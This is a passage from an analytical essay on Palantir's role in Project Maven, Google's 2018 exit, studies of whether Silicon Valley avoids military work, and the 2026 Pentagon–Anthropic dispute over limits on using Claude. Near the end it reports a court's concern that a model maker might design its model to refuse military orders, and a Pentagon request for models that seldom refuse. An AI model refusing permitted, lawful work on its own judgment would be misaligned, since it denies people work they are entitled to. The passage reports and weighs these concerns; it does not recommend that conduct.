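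In August 2026 a memo from Feinberg leaked with the subject line "Funding Palantir". *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it directed up to $243.9 million to the company without competition. The memo cites none of the legal grounds for skipping a competition. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) adds that it orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's software. This instruction is the most troubling item in the record, because an agency would normally start from a need and then look for a supplier. Contracting officers could still write the missing justifications when they place the orders, and $243.9 million is a maximum. But *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Pentagon officials left many questions about the memo unanswered that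 week.

Both explanations are probably right, for different years. The quality of the software, along with Cukor's confidence in the company, best explains how Palantir became established between 2018 and 2022. Since 2023, the cost of replacing the software has been at least as important in keeping it there. The Pentagon has taken some steps that could reduce that cost. Alongside the 2024 contract, it gave Palantir $33 million to bring other companies' software into what Breaking Defense describes as a "government owned, Palantir-operated data environment". If the government also owns the data connections, it could give them to a competitor and see whether Palantir's product would still win. If not, other companies can add features to MSS but will struggle to replace it.

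## What the episode shows about Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

Palantir's success with Maven can look like proof that Google was wrong to leave, or at least that leaving achieved nothing. People who admire the Google protesters think the same history confirmed the protesters' warning. Others doubt that Silicon Valley and the Pentagon were ever far apart. These arguments date from 2018 and 2019, and a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic revived them in 2026.

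### The charge against Google

Peter Thiel made the harshest attack on Google in a speech in Washington in July 2019, more than a year after the company announced that it would leave Maven. He said Google had made the "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military rather than the American one. His evidence was indirect, since he argued that the Chinese army could obtain whatever Google discovered at the AI laboratory it had opened in Beijing. Google denied working with the Chinese military. Poulson (2020), in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, quotes a milder criticism from Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, who did not see how Google could "aggressively pursue business in China" while avoiding the American military.

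Both men had money at stake. Oracle was competing for JEDI, the cloud contract that Google had also wanted, and Palantir had already sold licences under a Maven-related contract. Thiel's financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but his audience could not take that interest into account because Palantir's part in Maven was still secret.

In a 2019 Washington Post opinion piece, Karp argued, in Poulson's summary, that software developers should not take "elite" ethical stands at work and should keep their moral influence to the ballot box. He went further in *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book written with Nicholas Zamiska, arguing that Silicon Valley had wasted its talent on trivial consumer products and owed the country help with its defence. Palantir published a short manifesto based on the book in 2026.

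The ballot-box argument is incomplete. Voters choose the government that decides what weapons to buy, but no law obliged Google to sell it any, so an engineer who declines to build something is not overruling an election. Poulson adds that Palantir spends millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so it too seeks influence outside the ballot box. The book's claim of a duty to help avoids this problem, but a person could accept that duty in general and still refuse a programme that seemed likely to do harm.

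A more serious charge is that the refusal led to deaths. In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The officers involved did not have Maven's help. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance, writing on LinkedIn that the ten would be alive if the effort to apply AI to drone video "had not been delayed".

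This argument has some merit. During one live American raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A good model might have drawn attention to the children who were among the dead in Kabul. But the officers' main mistake was about intent. They had followed an aid worker's car for hours, believing that he was preparing an attack, and software that correctly labelled the vehicle as a car would not have changed their minds. Google's contract had also ended almost two and a half years earlier, and other companies had been building models for most of that time.

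A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, since software can spot civilians that people miss, but he concedes that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear. If targeting becomes quicker and cheaper, commanders may order more strikes, and fewer errors per strike could still mean more deaths.

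### Whether Google's exit slowed Maven down

Google's critics often claim both that its refusal was futile, because other companies quickly replaced it, and that it caused a deadly delay. These claims conflict, since quick replacement would have meant little harm, and a refusal that caused a deadly delay would not have been futile.

Most of the evidence suggests that Google was replaced quickly. During 2018, the year of the protest, Maven's software spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google's algorithms stayed in use for some months after the company left, and Microsoft was building new models before that use ended.

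Google's withdrawal probably still caused some disruption. The team lost Google's algorithms when Apple bought the company maintaining them, a loss it would have avoided if Google had stayed. Cukor also lost time on the map he had hoped to get from Google. Google had some of the best AI researchers in the world, so its later models might have been better than those of its replacements, but this is hard to assess because no public figures compare the suppliers' accuracy. A delay of months in parts of the project seems plausible, but not the delay of years that the Kabul argument depends on.

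### The case for the protesters

The protest changed Google's policy for more than six years. On 7 June 2018 Sundar Pichai published the company's AI principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed that pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

The pledge was narrower than many people remember. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google cited its principles when it dropped out of the JEDI competition in October 2018, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications. Poulson thinks Google mostly wanted to avoid an embarrassing loss to Amazon or Microsoft. In May 2020, Google won a contract for secure cloud services from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from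 technology companies.

The protesters' other claim, that Maven would help the military choose whom to strike, has held up well. Shanahan was already discussing targeting in November 2017, and Army officers began testing the software for it in 2020. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and predicted that "all this stuff will become automated". Another officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." These later remarks cannot by themselves prove what the Pentagon intended in 2017, but together with Shanahan's they make Google's assurance that the uses were "non-offensive" look naive at best.

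The Google employees were right, but their protest did not stop the targeting software from being built. The Pentagon found new suppliers, and Google eventually gave up its pledge on weapons. A defender of the protest could answer that the employees could only affect what Google did. Google left Maven, as their letter had asked, and kept the pledge for almost seven years.

It is harder to say whether the change of supplier altered what the military got. Google's managers had pitched much the same map that Cukor later asked Palantir for. Cukor and his superiors decided what the system was for, so Google would probably have built something similar if it had been willing. Its 2018 principles would hardly have allowed it to add the feature that matches targets with weapons, but it would not have had those principles without the protest.

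Google's withdrawal mattered for Palantir. According to Kraus, Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Google might have become just as hard to replace as Palantir did, but its staff would have been a continuing check on the work. The protest therefore probably affected who held the contract, and how much resistance there was inside the contractor, more than what the software was for.

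### Whether there was a divide at all

Poulson's 2020 study responded directly to the claim that Silicon Valley had abandoned the military. He is a former Google employee, but he worked from public records and published his methods. He used federal contract data from the start of 2016 to July 2020 to rank technology companies as suppliers to 26 military, law enforcement and other agencies.

Poulson ranked each agency's suppliers because the dollar amounts are unreliable. The government's database lists a contract's commitment, its ceiling and the value of the options used so far, and these can differ widely. When Microsoft won JEDI in October 2019, for example, the database showed a commitment of $0 and a ceiling of $10 billion. Poulson ranked the suppliers on all three measures and kept each company's best rank. IBM came second, third and nineteenth at Customs and Border Protection, so he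 recorded it as second.

Many technology companies sell through resellers, which hides their names. So for ten organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Poulson searched contract descriptions for company and product names, such as "azure" for Microsoft's cloud. He removed false matches by hand and added a cautious estimate of the money that had reached each company.

He concluded that talk of a massive divide was "anecdotal and qualitatively false". Of the well-known technology companies he studied, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be avoiding major military and law enforcement contracts. Hewlett Packard and its offshoots, IBM, Microsoft and Dell all did far more of this business than Palantir, whose highest rank was fourteenth, at Special Operations Command.

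Using each company's best rank is a weakness of the method, because a company can rank high on the strength of a large contract ceiling even if the government has spent almost nothing under it. Microsoft's direct contracts put it second at the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, but only because of JEDI, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2021. The rankings also treat all sales alike, though a company that sells laptops to the Navy may not be willing to build software that finds people in drone video, which is what the Google employees objected to. The Maven subcontracts that Poulson uncovered a year later are better evidence of that willingness, since they show Microsoft and Amazon doing that work.

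Michael Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, had reached a similar view without the data. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2019, the same month as Thiel's speech, he called coverage of Maven "overblown" and said Amazon and Microsoft were willing to help. Brown's job was to recruit such companies, so he had reason to play down the trouble, but he also knew better than most which companies were interested. The anthropologist Roberto González argued in a 2024 paper that big technology companies and venture capital firms were by then reshaping the military-industrial complex, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry was retreating from defense work.

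Eric Lofgren, who writes about defence purchasing, objected that Poulson had asked "all the wrong questions". In Acquisition Talk's *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?*, he accepted that Silicon Valley had not completely abandoned national security, but thought it had relative to its own history. He asked what share of each company's revenue came from the government, and put Microsoft's at less than half of one per cent in 2019. He concluded that the divide was economic, because "rounding errors in revenue" would not persuade companies to endure the pain of winning government work.

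Lofgren's figures are rough. He found only $16 million for Amazon in the 2020 fiscal year and warned that this might be too low. It probably was, since Amazon's Maven subcontracts alone came to more than that between February and October 2020. But even several times that amount would be tiny for Amazon, which supports his finding that few large technology companies depended on selling to the military, though Poulson showed that most were willing to do so. The small size of Google's contract also helps to explain its decision, because the contract was easy to give up once thousands of employees were angry about it, although the hope of larger deals complicated the choice.

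### From staff protest to contract terms

By 2026 companies and the Pentagon were arguing less about whether to work together than about who sets the limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of its model, Claude, and to permit "all lawful uses".

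Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding. The company said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use a law on essential industries to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these facts as undisputed.

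Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, striking down one of the two designations and the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind, and Pentagon officials had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

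A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing military work. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, even though Lin's ruling lifted the broader ban.

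Neither ruling is necessarily final. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin was still open in October.

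Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has put the government's case well. He said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders do need to know that software will work in a crisis. But Anthropic's limits were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the military used Claude. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The remaining worry, which Katsas raised, is that Anthropic might train a future model to refuse. The two courts differ mainly on how much evidence the Pentagon needs before it may act on that fear.

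The Pentagon cares about refusals by the models themselves. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the department wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. This makes the choice of supplier more important than it was in 2018. Unlike a computer-vision model, which marks whatever its makers trained it to find, a language model can refuse an order, and its maker influences when it does.

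### What one company's refusal says about the others

After both refusals, the Pentagon still had plenty of willing suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* adds Oracle. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

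That would be a changeover of about seven months, in line with the quick replacement of Google. The change may be harder in the Maven Smart System, which had used Claude. Prior (2026), in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*, thought replacing Claude could be slow and costly, but also quoted Sankar telling investors that Palantir's product "allows you to switch out models". Sankar had reason to reassure investors, so his remark doesn't settle how easy the switch has been.

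The two refusals were also very different. Google's employees forced a reluctant management to leave a project, and the company then promised not to work on weapons at all. Anthropic's leaders themselves refused, but they objected to only two uses and wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer. Their policy for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's case is therefore poor evidence that AI companies are unwilling to work with the military.

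Google withdrew from Project Maven after its staff protested, but Poulson notes that Clarifai, the start-up that built models for the project, responded to its own employee revolt by seeking more government work. He considers Clarifai more typical than Google because the Defense Innovation Unit buys mostly from start-ups.

Even so, Anthropic had support elsewhere in the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed another. Those filings opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic, which a company can do without sharing Anthropic's limits. Google and OpenAI signed their agreements with the Pentagon less than two months after their employees filed the brief.
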